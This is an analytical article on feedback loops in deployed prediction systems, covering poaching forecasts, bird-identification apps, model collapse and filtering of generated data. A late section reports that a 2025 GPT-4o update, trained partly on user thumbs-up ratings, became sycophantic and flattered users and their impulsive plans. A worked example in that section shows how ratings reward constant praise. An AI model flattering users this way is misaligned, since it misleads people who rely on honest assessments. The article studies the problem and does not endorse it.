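Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, describe PAWS, a system that forecasts poaching and plans patrol routes. They used records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth National Parks in Uganda and from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They divided each park into one-square-kilometre cells and time into periods, usually of three months. For each cell and period, the data include the distance rangers patrolled and whether they found signs of poaching, such as a snare or a bullet cartridge. The data also include features of each cell, such as its distance from roads, rivers and villages.

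The distance patrolled is itself an estimate, because rangers typically log their position only once every 30 minutes and the researchers reconstructed each route by joining successive positions. Srepok's rangers ride motorbikes, so they travel farther between logged positions, and snares are probably easier to miss.

A snare found in a cell proves that a poacher was there, but finding nothing can mean either that the cell had no snares or that rangers missed them. Rangers found poaching in 14.3% of the records from Murchison Falls, 4.7% of those from Queen Elizabeth and 0.36% of those from Srepok. The share rose with patrol effort.

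In *Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability*, Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and Beale (2020) measured how often searchers miss snares. Local guides hid 886 harmless dummy snares in Keo Seima Wildlife Sanctuary, Cambodia, and teams of three then searched 500-by-500-metre plots. The chance of finding a given snare was about 8% after 15 minutes, 20% after 60 minutes and 30% after 90 minutes. Three separate searches of each plot found only 42% of the snares in total.

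### Forecasts that allow for effort

PAWS handles unreliable blanks by training several classifiers, each with a different minimum level of patrol effort. Each classifier is trained on every find, but only on blanks from cells where rangers patrolled at least that much. PAWS then combines the classifiers using the weights that best predicted held-out records.

Xu and colleagues trained on three years of data at a time and tested on the fourth. With Gaussian processes, which also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions, the filtering raised the average AUROC from 0.633 to 0.697 in Murchison Falls, from 0.635 to 0.721 in Queen Elizabeth and from 0.619 to 0.784 in Srepok. The test labels were also rangers' finds, so these scores measure how well PAWS predicts what rangers find rather than all poaching.

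The filter can also introduce an error. Suppose poachers are active in 20 of 100 cells in each of two districts. Rangers detect half of the active cells in the first district and a tenth in the second, which they rarely patrol. The records show 10 finds and 90 blanks in the first district, and 2 finds and 98 blanks in the second. A classifier that drops all the blanks from the second district is left with only the 2 finds and would rate the whole district as extremely dangerous. Combining classifiers with different thresholds limits this error but does not rule it out.

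The researchers also tested the forecasts in the field. They chose places that rangers had seldom patrolled, grouped them by predicted risk and did not tell the rangers which group each place belonged to. Dividing by distance gives a different picture from dividing by cells:

| Trial | Predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with finds | Distance (km) | Share of cells with finds | Cells with finds per 100 km |
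|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 18 | 6 | 71.6 | 33% | 8.4 |
| | Medium | 21 | 5 | 31.9 | 24% | 15.7 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 | 12.6 | 20% | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 36 | 17 | 197.4 | 47% | 8.6 |
| | Medium | 34 | 7 | 83.4 | 21% | 8.4 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 | 45.1 | 8% | 2.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 | 103.8 | 33% | 13.5 |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 | 111.4 | 13% | 4.5 |
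| | Low | 36 | 0 | 84.1 | 0% | 0 |

In the first Murchison Falls trial, rangers found poaching in a larger share of high-risk cells than low-risk ones, but they also walked about three times as far in each high-risk cell. Low-risk cells had more finds per kilometre, though with only 13 finds in the trial, this could be chance. Each cell also counts as at most one find, so the figure per kilometre is too low where rangers searched most. The first Srepok trial gives much better evidence, because effort was similar in all three risk groups and their ranking is the same by share of cells and by finds per kilometre. A second Srepok trial had a similar result, with poaching found in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and 2 of 25 medium-risk ones.

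Srepok's rangers removed over 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with their usual 200 or 300. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier field test for comparing its finds with historical averages, since other things may have changed, and this comparison has the same weakness.

### The true rate as a feedback coefficient

A park that retrains PAWS on what its own patrols find could create the same feedback loop as predictive policing. Ecologists correct for search effort, while performative prediction offers a way to measure feedback. In a simple case, the two corrections are the same calculation. The derivation below follows from combining the equations in Hardt's paper with those in the poaching studies, but it doesn't appear in any of them.

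Let λ be the true rate of snares in an area, e the distance that rangers patrol there, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) the amount of ground they effectively search per kilometre. If finds are proportional to effort,

expected finds = κλe.

Suppose the park sets effort in proportion to the last prediction, f, so that e = cf. Then

expected finds = κcλf.

Hardt writes the average outcome as s + βf, where s is the stable signal and β the strength of feedback. Matching the two expressions gives

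s = 0 and β = κcλ.

The recorded finds have no stable signal, because an area with a prediction of zero gets no patrols and so produces no finds. The true rate is still in the data as part of the feedback coefficient.

Hardt's update rule allows each area to have its own β. With no signal and no penalty, retraining on the latest finds multiplies each area's prediction by its β. If areas A and B start with equal predictions, then after n retrainings

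prediction for A / prediction for B = (λ_A / λ_B)ⁿ.

A fixed patrol budget can change c from round to round, but c is the same for both areas, so it cancels out of the ratio.

Suppose A has 12 snares per square kilometre and B has 10, and poachers replace whatever rangers remove. Rangers patrol 100 km per round and effectively search a strip 50 metres wide, so κ = 0.05:

| Retrainings | Ratio of predictions | A's share of patrols | Finds in A | Finds in B | Finds per km in A | Finds per km in B |
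|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 30 | 25 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 32.7 | 22.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 71% | 42.8 | 14.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 86% | 51.7 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 38 | 97% | 58.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

After ten retrainings, A gets 86% of the patrols although it has only 55% of the snares. This drift is faster than in the urn model, where older finds stay in the record and slow it.

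Finds per kilometre equal κλ, which is also β/c, so an ecologist who divides finds by effort gets the same answer as an analyst who works out the feedback coefficient. As with other effort corrections, the answer is only relative (A has 1.2 times B's rate) unless they also know κ.

Hardt proves that rescaling the predictions to a fixed size after every retraining makes them converge to the direction of the stable signal, even if positive feedback is very strong. A fixed patrol budget has a similar effect to rescaling. But the proof assumes a signal above zero, and its simplest form also assumes equal feedback everywhere, so it does not apply here. Patrols that ignore the predictions would restore a signal. If the park split a fifth of its patrols evenly and allocated the rest by prediction, A's share would settle at about 66%, still above the correct 55%.

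### When finds per kilometre mislead

The derivation assumes finds are proportional to effort, but rangers eventually run out of snares to find. *Expand or better manage protected areas* (2025) models the chance of missing a snare as falling exponentially with patrol effort. In this model, if an hour's search finds 20% of the snares, six hours find 74%. Suppose two plots each contain 100 snares, and rangers search the first for one hour and the second for six. They find 20 snares per hour in the first plot and about 12 per hour in the second, so the plot they searched longer looks safer. Correcting for effort this way would then send too few patrols to the places that already get the most.

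Dividing the number of snares found by the detection probability instead of by hours gives the right answer, 100 snares in each plot. To do this, the park needs a detection curve from an experiment such as the one in Keo Seima.

As search effort increases, yes-or-no records level off much sooner than counts. If a cell has ten snares and rangers have a 20% chance of finding each one in an hour, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one. A second hour raises the chance for each snare to 36%, but the chance of finding at least one rises only to 99%. Parks that keep counts can therefore correct for effort over a wider range than parks that record only whether rangers found anything.

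Differences in terrain can reverse a ranking of areas by snares found. O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, also hid dummy snares in Keo Seima. On walks of about two kilometres, teams found 15% of them in mixed forest and 26% in evergreen forest. At those rates, teams would find an average of 1.8 snares in a mixed-forest cell with 12 and 2.6 in an evergreen cell with 10, so finds per kilometre would wrongly rank the evergreen cell as worse. The experiment produced only 46 detections, so the difference between habitats is uncertain, and Ibbett and colleagues found no clear effect of habitat within a smaller area of varied forest.

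They did find large differences between people, with three searchers making over 40% of the finds. If a park sends its best searchers wherever the model predicts the most poaching, κ rises with the prediction, and dividing by distance no longer removes the feedback.

Estimates also become less precise as rangers visit an area less. In the table above, the estimate for B stays correct on average, but after 20 retrainings it depends on about one find per round. Its standard error is then nearly 90% of the estimate, compared with 20% at the start. Once patrols stop entirely, finds per kilometre can't be calculated because both finds and kilometres are zero. Hardt's method has the same limit because it also needs overlap.

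The patrol planner in PAWS could make this worse. It gives less value to visiting cells with uncertain forecasts, which steers rangers away from places with little data. In Murchison Falls, uncertainty was highest in the south-east, where rangers had patrolled very little. Xu and colleagues report that this cautious planning increases snare detection by an average of 30%, but they calculated the gain from the model's own uncertainty-adjusted forecasts, not from patrols. They note that a park could also use the uncertainty estimates to send rangers to places with little data.

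### Separating detection from deterrence

Rangers had patrolled parts of north-western Murchison Falls heavily, and PAWS predicted that they would find little poaching there. Xu and colleagues concluded that rangers should patrol elsewhere. That is good advice if poachers have no interest in the area, but if the patrols keep poachers away, withdrawing them could bring the poaching back.

Patrol records can't be used to estimate deterrence if patrol effort never changes. Suppose rangers patrol an area for 10 km every month and find 0.6 snares per kilometre. Those records would fit either an area where patrols have no deterrent effect or one where deterrence halves a rate that would otherwise be 1.2 per kilometre.

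Changing the effort separates them, provided that poachers respond with a delay. Suppose the park cuts patrols to 5 km, and poachers react to the previous month's effort:

| Month | Distance patrolled | Finds without deterrence | Finds with deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10 km | 6 | 6 |
| First month after | 5 km | 3 | 3 |
| Second month after | 5 km | 3 | 4.2 |

Finds halve immediately in both cases, because rangers are searching half as much. Only deterrence explains the rise in the following month.

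Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, used this timing in data from the two Ugandan parks for 2010 to 2016. They modelled the log-odds of a find in cell i as

aᵢ + b × current effort + g × past effort.

The term aᵢ measures how attractive cell i is to poachers, b measures detection and g measures deterrence. An earlier analysis compared months of high and low effort without including current effort, so it could not separate the effect of poachers leaving from that of rangers searching less.

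In Queen Elizabeth National Park, with three-month periods, an extra standard deviation of current effort (1.6 km) nearly doubled the odds of a find, while an extra standard deviation of effort in the previous period (1.4 km) lowered them by about 7%. With yearly periods, an extra standard deviation of past effort lowered the odds by 26%. The estimate of g was negative in all eight combinations of park and period.

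The researchers then replaced past effort with past finds. Poachers rarely meet rangers. Only 111 of the 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth were direct sightings of poachers, so poachers may learn about patrols mainly when their snares disappear. Past finds had a stronger effect than past effort in six of the eight combinations, and lowered the odds by about 40% in the yearly data.

Part of that effect could be an artefact of the model. If patrols deter nobody and rangers find poaching in a cell in only one year out of seven, at random, the year after the find is always a year without one, while the find itself usually follows a year without one. A model that gives each cell its own baseline compares that cell's years with one another, so finds would appear to deter poachers. This artefact is stronger when there are fewer periods, and the reported effect is largest in the yearly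 data.

The study also found more poaching in a cell after finds in neighbouring cells, which the researchers interpret as poachers moving away from patrols. But the same pattern would appear if poaching spread through a whole neighbourhood over several months. The researchers describe the effect as strongest for the nearest neighbours, but the reported coefficient is largest for the widest area (0.562, against 0.399 for the nearest). They give no standard errors, and several estimates are almost identical for the two parks, which is surprising because the parks differ in terrain and poaching rates.

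Many park managers use a simpler check, plotting finds per unit of effort against effort. They take a downward slope as a sign of deterrence, but it can also appear if patrols increase while poaching falls for another reason, such as lower demand for meat. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, simulated patrols with and without deterrence and found that these plots often gave the wrong diagnosis. Plotting the change in finds per unit of effort against the previous change in effort worked much better, giving a clear downward slope with deterrence and an almost flat line without it, as long as the analyst roughly knew how quickly poachers respond.

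The method becomes less reliable when snares last a long time. In the simulations, changes in effort explained 89% of the variation in the plot when every snare disappeared within one period, but only 6% when 80% of the snares that rangers missed survived into the next period. Long-lasting snares can also produce a false sign of deterrence in other analyses, because rangers who clear an area find fewer old snares there next time, even if poachers set as many new ones as before.

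*Evidence of deterrence from patrol data* (Dancer, Keane and colleagues, 2022) tested the new plots on 7,082 patrols in four parks in Africa and South-East Asia. More patrolling was followed by fewer snare finds in one park and fewer sightings of people in two. The plots could not show whether poachers had stopped or moved, and a flat line did not prove that patrols had no effect.

Another approach is to change deterrence without changing search effort. *The effect of warning signs on the presence of snare traps* compares two parts of a Ugandan rainforest. In the part with warning signs, the proportion of patrol days on which patrols found snares fell from the first year to the second, and search effort did not explain the fall. The part without signs showed no significant change. Because the study had only one area of each kind, some other local change could have caused the fall. A park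 could address this by putting up signs in many randomly chosen areas while keeping patrols the same.

### An occupancy model inside a generative model

*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the occupancy likelihood with a generative model called WildFlow. One neural network first estimates the probability r that poachers are active in a cell in a given month, while another estimates the chance of detection on each visit from the terrain and the distance patrolled. A generative model then learns to reproduce the estimates of r from the features of the cell and its neighbours and from the previous month's patrols, which are included to account for deterrence. Because parks have little data, the generative model starts from a simple linear model's forecast instead of random noise.

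Kong and colleagues measured performance with AUPR, which is high when most of the cells a model ranks as riskiest have finds. In Murchison Falls, WildFlow averaged 0.411 over five test years, compared with 0.384 for the best alternative. In Queen Elizabeth, it averaged 0.205 over three years, compared with 0.186 for an ordinary linear occupancy model. Removing the detection part lowered WildFlow's Murchison Falls score to 0.297.

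Allowing for current effort therefore improves forecasts of finds. But the forecast multiplies r by the chance of detection, so underestimating r can cancel out overestimating detection, as in single-visit wildlife surveys. The researchers also tested the model only on groups of cells around the places with the most recorded poaching, so the scores do not measure how well it works where rangers seldom go.

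The first step has a more serious weakness. The network that estimates r takes as an input whether rangers found poaching in that cell and month. The occupancy likelihood is highest at r = 0 for a month without finds and at r = 1 for a month with a find. A network that copied the record would therefore fit the data as well as possible while treating every month without finds as a month without poaching, which is the mistake occupancy models are supposed to prevent. This cannot happen in an ordinary occupancy model, because the estimated chance of presence does not depend on that month's result. Limits on the network or its training might prevent it in WildFlow, but a good score at forecasting finds would not show whether they did.

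Repeat visits also work differently for snares than for toads. Rangers remove the snares they find, so a second visit in the same month may correctly find nothing. The model, however, assumes that poaching in a cell stays the same all month.

Kong and colleagues plan field trials in Murchison Falls and in Cross River National Park, Nigeria. Rangers will not know each area's predicted risk, and they will patrol the high-, medium- and low-risk groups with similar effort. This would avoid the ambiguity of the first Murchison Falls trial, in 2017, though snares could still be easier to find in one group's terrain than in another's.

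## What changes when a model supplies the labels or text it later trains on?

A patrol model influences where rangers look, but the rangers write the reports, and the snares they report are real. In other systems, the model's own answers become part of the data it later trains on.

### Birds identified by an app

Merlin Bird ID, a phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, has identified birds from their songs and calls since 2021. The lab also runs eBird, a database of over two billion bird records that people submit as checklists. Recordings attached to those checklists help train Merlin, according to Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes*. If a user accepts Merlin's answer and uploads the recording under that name, the app's guess can become a training label.

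Cornell plans to shorten this route. In July 2026, TechRadar's *An update to the popular Merlin Bird ID app will turn millions* reported, citing the Guardian, that a future update would send Merlin's identifications to eBird automatically. The automatic transfer does not appear to have begun. In September 2026, eBird's help pages described a manual route, in which a user shares a Merlin recording to a checklist and chooses the species it belongs to. eBird asks users to confirm that the bird is audible in the recording and to verify the identification independently, but relies on them to do so.

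Volunteer reviewers also question unusual reports. One reviewer in Maryland told Audubon that he used to follow up on at most 50 reports in a typical migration season, and that the number had grown dramatically as more people relied on Merlin. Many of these reports are of the Philadelphia vireo, an uncommon bird that sounds almost exactly like the common red-eyed vireo. Merlin analyses sound in three-second pieces, and telling the two birds apart requires listening for longer. But Merlin's project manager thinks birders probably overlooked Philadelphia vireos in the past, so more reports could mean more false detections, fewer missed birds or both.

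Goodman, in *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys*, describes a direct comparison from 2023, based on 144 paired counts by people and by Merlin:

| | People | Merlin |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 382 | 222 |
| Share of identifications that were correct | 92% | 86% |
| Species that only they identified correctly | 8 | 4 |

Merlin also reported 12 species that were not there. Goodman concludes that a person was 72% more likely than Merlin to detect a bird that was present, which is the ratio of the two totals. If those totals include wrong identifications, the gap in correct detections was about 84%. Two devices running Merlin at the same time produced different species lists in 57% of the counts, so the chance of detecting a bird depends on the phone as well as the software.

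Goodman recommends using the Merlin app as a second observer and having people settle disagreements. The two sets of detections could then be used in a capture-recapture estimate, but a person and an app may both miss distant or quiet birds, which would make the estimate too low.

Even correct identifications can distort a long-term record. Suppose birders report a high-pitched warbler on 20% of checklists from places where it lives, and on 30% once they use the Merlin app. If half of them adopt the app, the figure rises to 25%, and the warbler seems a quarter more common than before. Crowley, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intra-observer variation in species detections reveals diverse patterns of change*, developed an index that tracks how each eBird user's detection rate changes from year to year, for example after adopting a new tool. The index improved predictions for most species.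 They tested how it responds to changes in the number of species people report. False identifications also raise that number, so a user whom Merlin often misleads could look more skilled.

The European Bird Census Council recommends not using the Merlin app in official breeding bird surveys, according to a Guardian article quoted in Suzanne's Mom's Blog. In the same article, Richard Gregory of the RSPB, a British bird charity, says the app identified his dachshund as a mallard. Jessie Barry, one of Merlin's leaders, replies that researchers who use data from the app will deal with the quality problems, and that collecting more data is better than not collecting it.

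iNaturalist, a website where people post photos of plants and animals, has a similar loop. Its image model suggests a species, many users accept the suggestion, and the accepted names help train the next model. In the iNaturalist forum thread *Computer vision problem*, one user argues that the only way to fix this for a particular group of species is to feed good data into the system. That is an opinion, not a measurement of how strong the loop is. But the site's main quality check has an obvious weakness. A record can reach "research grade" once two people agree on the species, and if both of them accepted the model's suggestion, they have added nothing to it.

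### Models that allow false detections

Ordinary occupancy models treat every detection as correct. When an app supplies the detections, correcting only for missed birds can make the estimate worse.

Suppose a species lives at 400 of 1,000 sites. On each visit, an app has a 50% chance of reporting it at those 400 sites and a 10% chance of wrongly reporting it at the other 600. After two visits to every site, the app will, on average, have reported the species twice at 106 sites, once at 308 and never at 586.

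The share of sites with any report is 41%, which is close to the true 40% only because the misses and the false reports cancel out. Of the 260 sites with a report on the first visit, 106 had another on the second, so the ordinary correction estimates detection at 106/260 = 0.41 and occupancy at 0.26/0.41, or about 64%.

Miller et al. add false reports to the model. Let q be the chance of a false report on a visit to an empty site. A site with a report on the first visit and none on the second then has probability

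ψp(1 − p) + (1 − ψ)q(1 − q).

The first term covers occupied sites and the second covers empty ones. Two visits cannot determine three unknowns, because the three counts must add up to 1,000, so only two of them are independent. More visits still leave an ambiguity, because swapping ψ with 1 − ψ and p with q does not change the probability of any history. The data would fit equally well if the species lived at 60% of sites and the app reported it on 10% of visits to those sites and 50% of visits to empty ones. Analysts can rule that out by assuming that the app is more likely to report the species at an occupied site than at an empty one.

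Verifying a subset of the sites is a better solution. Suppose experts check every recording behind the app's reports at 100 randomly chosen sites. On the first visit the app reported the species at 26 of them, and the experts confirm 20 reports and reject 6. At 10 of the 20 confirmed sites, they also confirm a second-visit report. Detection is therefore 10/20 = 0.5, and occupancy is 0.20/0.5 = 40%. The 6 false reports came from the 60 empty sites, so q is 6/60 = 10%. The full model combines the verified and unverified sites in one likelihood with the same ψ, p and q. The experts' checks show how often the app errs, and the other 900 sites make the occupancy estimate more precise.

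The experts have to be right, and the sites they check have to be typical. eBird's reviewers concentrate on unusual reports, which helps keep false rarities out of the database. But if Merlin mistakes a Philadelphia vireo for a red-eyed vireo, the report looks ordinary and nobody questions it. An error rate based on reviewed reports would not apply to unreviewed ones.

Errors also need to be independent between visits. Northern mockingbirds imitate other species, and Audubon reports that Merlin often names the imitated species. If a mockingbird lives at a site where that species is absent, and Merlin misidentifies its song on every visit, the model will classify the site as occupied, and more visits will only reinforce the mistake. eBird's *Merlin Sound ID* tells users that 20 identifications by Merlin are no more useful than one, because the app "can get tricked repeatedly".

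A model may also repeat its own errors when it checks labels it helped produce. Tampa Audubon reports that Merlin now examines photos that people submit to eBird. If Merlin misidentified the bird for the user, it may make the same mistake when it examines the photo.

### Records without provenance

Analysts can correct for an app's answers only if they know which records contain them. Suppose 60% of the records in a file name species A and the rest name species B. The app says A in 80% of the cases where users accept its answer. If w is the share of records that are app answers, then

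60% = w × 80% + (1 − w) × (share of A among independent labels).

The independent share depends on w:

| App answers as a share of all records | Share of A among independent labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 0% |

Every row produces the same file, so more records would not show which row is correct. The file needs to include each label's provenance, or where it came from. This has to include whether a person typed the name after seeing the app's answer, since those labels are not independent of the app's answer either.

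Provenance records let us calculate the share of A among independent labels, but this is the true share only if the assisted cases resemble the others. The two groups may differ because people use the app mainly for songs they cannot recognise, or because beginners use it in different places from experts. Suppose half of the records are app answers and the independent half is correctly labeled, with 40% A. If nobody knows which birds were in the assisted half, the true share of A could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Experts could narrow that range by checking a random sample of the assisted recordings. If they found A in 50% of them, the overall share would be about 45%.

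The effect of retraining on such a file depends on how the model chooses its answers. Some recordings are too unclear to identify by sound. People label 40% of these A, and in each new dataset half the labels for them come from people and half from the app. If the first dataset is 80% A and the app names A as often as its training data did, the share of A in later datasets is 60%, 50%, 45% and so on, approaching 40%.

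If the app instead always gives the likelier answer, the first dataset determines which of two stable results occurs. After a dataset with 60% A, the app answers A every time, so the next dataset and every later one have 70% A. If A had started just below 50%, the app would never have given that answer, and A's share would have settled at 20%.

### Model collapse

A language model normally picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, so its output is closer to the first case. But random sampling causes a different problem if a model trains only on text its predecessor generated.

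Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain rare bird, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 37%. If that happened, a successor that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would never mention the bird, and neither would any later model. Other topics become more common for a while by chance, but a topic that has disappeared cannot return. Real models generalise beyond the exact words they have seen, which can slow the loss.

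Models can degrade when they train on text that earlier models generated, a process researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in 2024 with an experiment that trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models produced repetitive or meaningless text.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the mathematics for a simple model, a bell curve. Each generation draws n numbers from the current curve and fits a new one. If the new numbers replace the old data, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. The result changes if each generation's numbers join a pool that began with real data. According to a 2025 result that they credit to Kazdan and colleagues, the average variance then settles at

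sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its original value. That is 84% for n = 10 and 98% for n = 100. The first few generations do most of the damage, because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool than the last.

The 2024 result therefore shows the risk of discarding real data, which developers can avoid doing. It does not imply that every use of generated text leads to collapse.

### How long the first model's influence lasts

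A starting model can also be wrong for reasons other than sampling. Hardt calculates how quickly its errors fade, assuming unlimited data in every round so that sampling plays no part. Real text has the distribution P*, which acts as the stable signal, and the model after round t has the distribution Pₜ. Each round's training data contain a share λ of text from the latest model and a share 1 − λ of fresh real text, so

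Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ.

The same calculation took species A from 80% towards 40%. Each round multiplies the gap between the model and real text by λ. With 10% fresh text, the gap shrinks by a tenth per round. With no fresh text, the model doesn't change, because training on unlimited samples of its own text reproduces it perfectly.

The fresh share can shrink over time, for example if human writing becomes a smaller part of the internet. Hardt proves that the starting model's influence disappears if and only if the fresh shares add up to infinity or one round uses only fresh text. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, and after t rounds the gap is 1/(t + 1) of its original size. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not, because they add up to only about 0.64, and the gap never falls below half its original size.

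Influence fades much more slowly if developers keep all the old generated text. When every round adds the same amounts to a growing pool, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to t raised to the power of minus the fresh share. This table applies Hardt's formulas to a starting pool as large as one round's additions:

| Fresh share of each round's new data | Rounds | Gap left if old data are discarded | Gap left if all data are kept |
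|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1% | 34% |
| 50% | 100 | nearly 0 | 11% |

This result and the advice to accumulate data concern different errors, so they don't conflict. In the bell-curve model, keeping the original pool protects against losses from sampling because that pool is real data. The original pool in Hardt's calculation may already be flawed, in which case keeping it preserves the flaw. Developers who can tell real text from generated text could keep the real text and drop the old generated text.

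"Fresh" text must also be independent of the model. Suppose 10% of each round's data comes from a new web crawl that the developer takes to be human writing, but a fifth of that crawl is the model's own output. The true fresh share is then 8%, and the gap shrinks more slowly. The result is worse if other companies' models wrote that fifth and their output does not change, because the developer's model would then converge to the crawl's mixture of human and machine text. The developer could not tell the two kinds of text apart from the crawl alone.

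Hardt's result also assumes that the generated text is a fair sample of what the model would write. In practice, people usually publish the outputs they like, and developers filter generated data before training on it.

### Checking and selecting generated data

Filtering can remove mistakes from generated text. Qiao and colleagues describe methods that score the text against correct answers and keep the best. They also cite work suggesting that a model trained on data selected by an ideal verifier could outperform one trained only on real data. For mathematics and software, a proof checker or a set of tests can act as the verifier without relying on the model's own evaluation of its output.

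Even a perfect verifier leaves a selected sample. Suppose a model attempts 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The verifier passes 450 easy solutions and 50 hard ones, so the next training set is 90% easy problems even though every solution in it is correct. The solve rate acts as a detection probability, which the developer can measure by having the model attempt each problem many times. Inverse propensity weighting, which weights each solution by one over its problem's solve rate, can then restore the balance, except for problems the model never solves.

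A verifier that accepts only a narrow range of data causes more serious damage. Qiao and colleagues prove that selecting outputs close to a fixed target shrinks the variance to zero, even when the pool keeps all its original data. Their example is a hospital or bank that can compare generated records only with its own unrepresentative ones.

This can happen quickly. Suppose outputs follow a bell curve and a filter keeps the quarter closest to the average. Those outputs have only about 3% of the variance of the full set. If each round adds as many selected outputs as there were real data at the start, the pool's variance falls to 52% of its original value after one round, 10% after ten and about 1% after a hundred. The real data stay in the pool, but their share of it shrinks each round.

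Qiao and colleagues tested selection on image generators, using ten data holders with very different images. They compared three existing filters with random selection. Lower scores on FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, are better:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| K-means | 102 | 89 | 87 |
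| CenterMatch | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| CovMatch | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Shared reference, first version | 71 | 65 | 69 |
| Shared reference, second version | 85 | 69 | 75 |

Two of the three filters did worse than random selection on both sets of object images, but all three did better on faces. A narrow reference can therefore make results worse, but does not always do so. The last two rows show Qiao and colleagues' proposed remedy, in which the data holders build a combined reference without exchanging their raw images. It gave the best scores on all three datasets. The researchers did not add the original training images to the growing pool, so the experiments do not show how much keeping them would have helped.

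Developers could instead try to detect generated text and remove it. Suppose models wrote 300 of 1,000 web pages, and a detector flags 80% of the generated pages and 5% of the human-written ones, or 275 pages. Deleting those leaves 665 human-written pages and 60 generated ones, so the generated share falls from 30% to about 8%.

The detector can also estimate how much generated text there was, in the same way that a verified subset corrects an app's bird reports. If the error rates are known, the generated share is

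(flagged share − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = (27.5% − 5%) / 75% = 30%.

Those error rates become outdated when new models write differently. If the detector catches only 40% of text from newer models, it flags 155 pages, and the formula estimates that 14% of the pages are generated instead of the true 30%. After the developer deletes the flagged pages, 21% of the remaining pages are still generated. To notice the error, the developer would need recent pages whose origin it knows.

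Wrongly flagged pages also matter because they are unlikely to be a random 5% of human writing. If the detector misclassifies plain or formulaic prose as machine text, deleting flagged pages removes a larger share of that prose than of other human writing. The filter then creates the kind of narrower target that Qiao and colleagues warn about.

### Ratings of a model's own answers

Companies also train chatbots on user feedback about their answers. Users supply the labels in this case, but only after reading the model's answer, and they don't label the other answers it could have given.

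In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

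An example shows how ratings could have this effect. Suppose users ask a chatbot to assess their business plans, half of which are seriously flawed, and give a thumbs-up at these rates:

| | Chatbot praises the plan | Chatbot criticises the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 90% | 40% |
| Flawed plan | 80% | 50% |

A chatbot that assesses every plan correctly gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time, the average of 90% when it praises a good plan and 50% when it criticises a bad one. A chatbot that praises every plan gets 85%, even though half of them are bad. Training on the ratings therefore favours constant praise, and more ratings only make that outcome more certain. A randomised trial that used the same ratings to measure success would also score constant praise higher.

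Retraining would not correct this, because the ratings consistently reflect users' liking for praise. They measure approval accurately, but the company wanted to know whether the answers were good. To separate approval from quality, it would need another source of judgments for at least a random sample of conversations, such as experts who assess the plans without seeing the chatbot's answer or the user's rating.

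Ratings are also selective labels, because most users never leave one. If 60% of users are satisfied, but dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate an answer, a third of the ratings will be positive. An update that made dissatisfied users less likely to leave ratings would raise the share of positive ratings even if the answers did not improve.

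## What must be collected during deployment so that the data can be corrected later?

Nobody can find out afterwards whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan, so an organisation has to create evidence about such outcomes while the system is running. It can add small random changes to predictions, assign some predictions at random, accept or check some cases the model would not select, or keep some people unaffected by the model's predictions.

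### Adding noise to predictions

Suppose a search engine scores how "newsy" each result is, partly from how often people click on it. If the engine features high-scoring results, they get more clicks, so their scores rise further. The feedback comes through the model's inputs, while the model stays the same. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) uses this example to introduce a method for measuring such loops.

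If engineers knew every feedback route, they could switch off the rule that features results and compare the data with and without it. In a large system, classifiers feed into one another and nobody knows all the routes. Switching off the whole model may not be possible either, because other software depends on its output. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) discusses models whose output goes straight into automated production systems.

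In the simplest version of the method, feedback is linear:

next prediction = next prediction without feedback + β × published prediction.

Before publishing each prediction, the engineers add a random number ν and record it. Trends and news events cannot be related to ν, so the next prediction can depend on it only through feedback. The estimate is

β̂ = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν).

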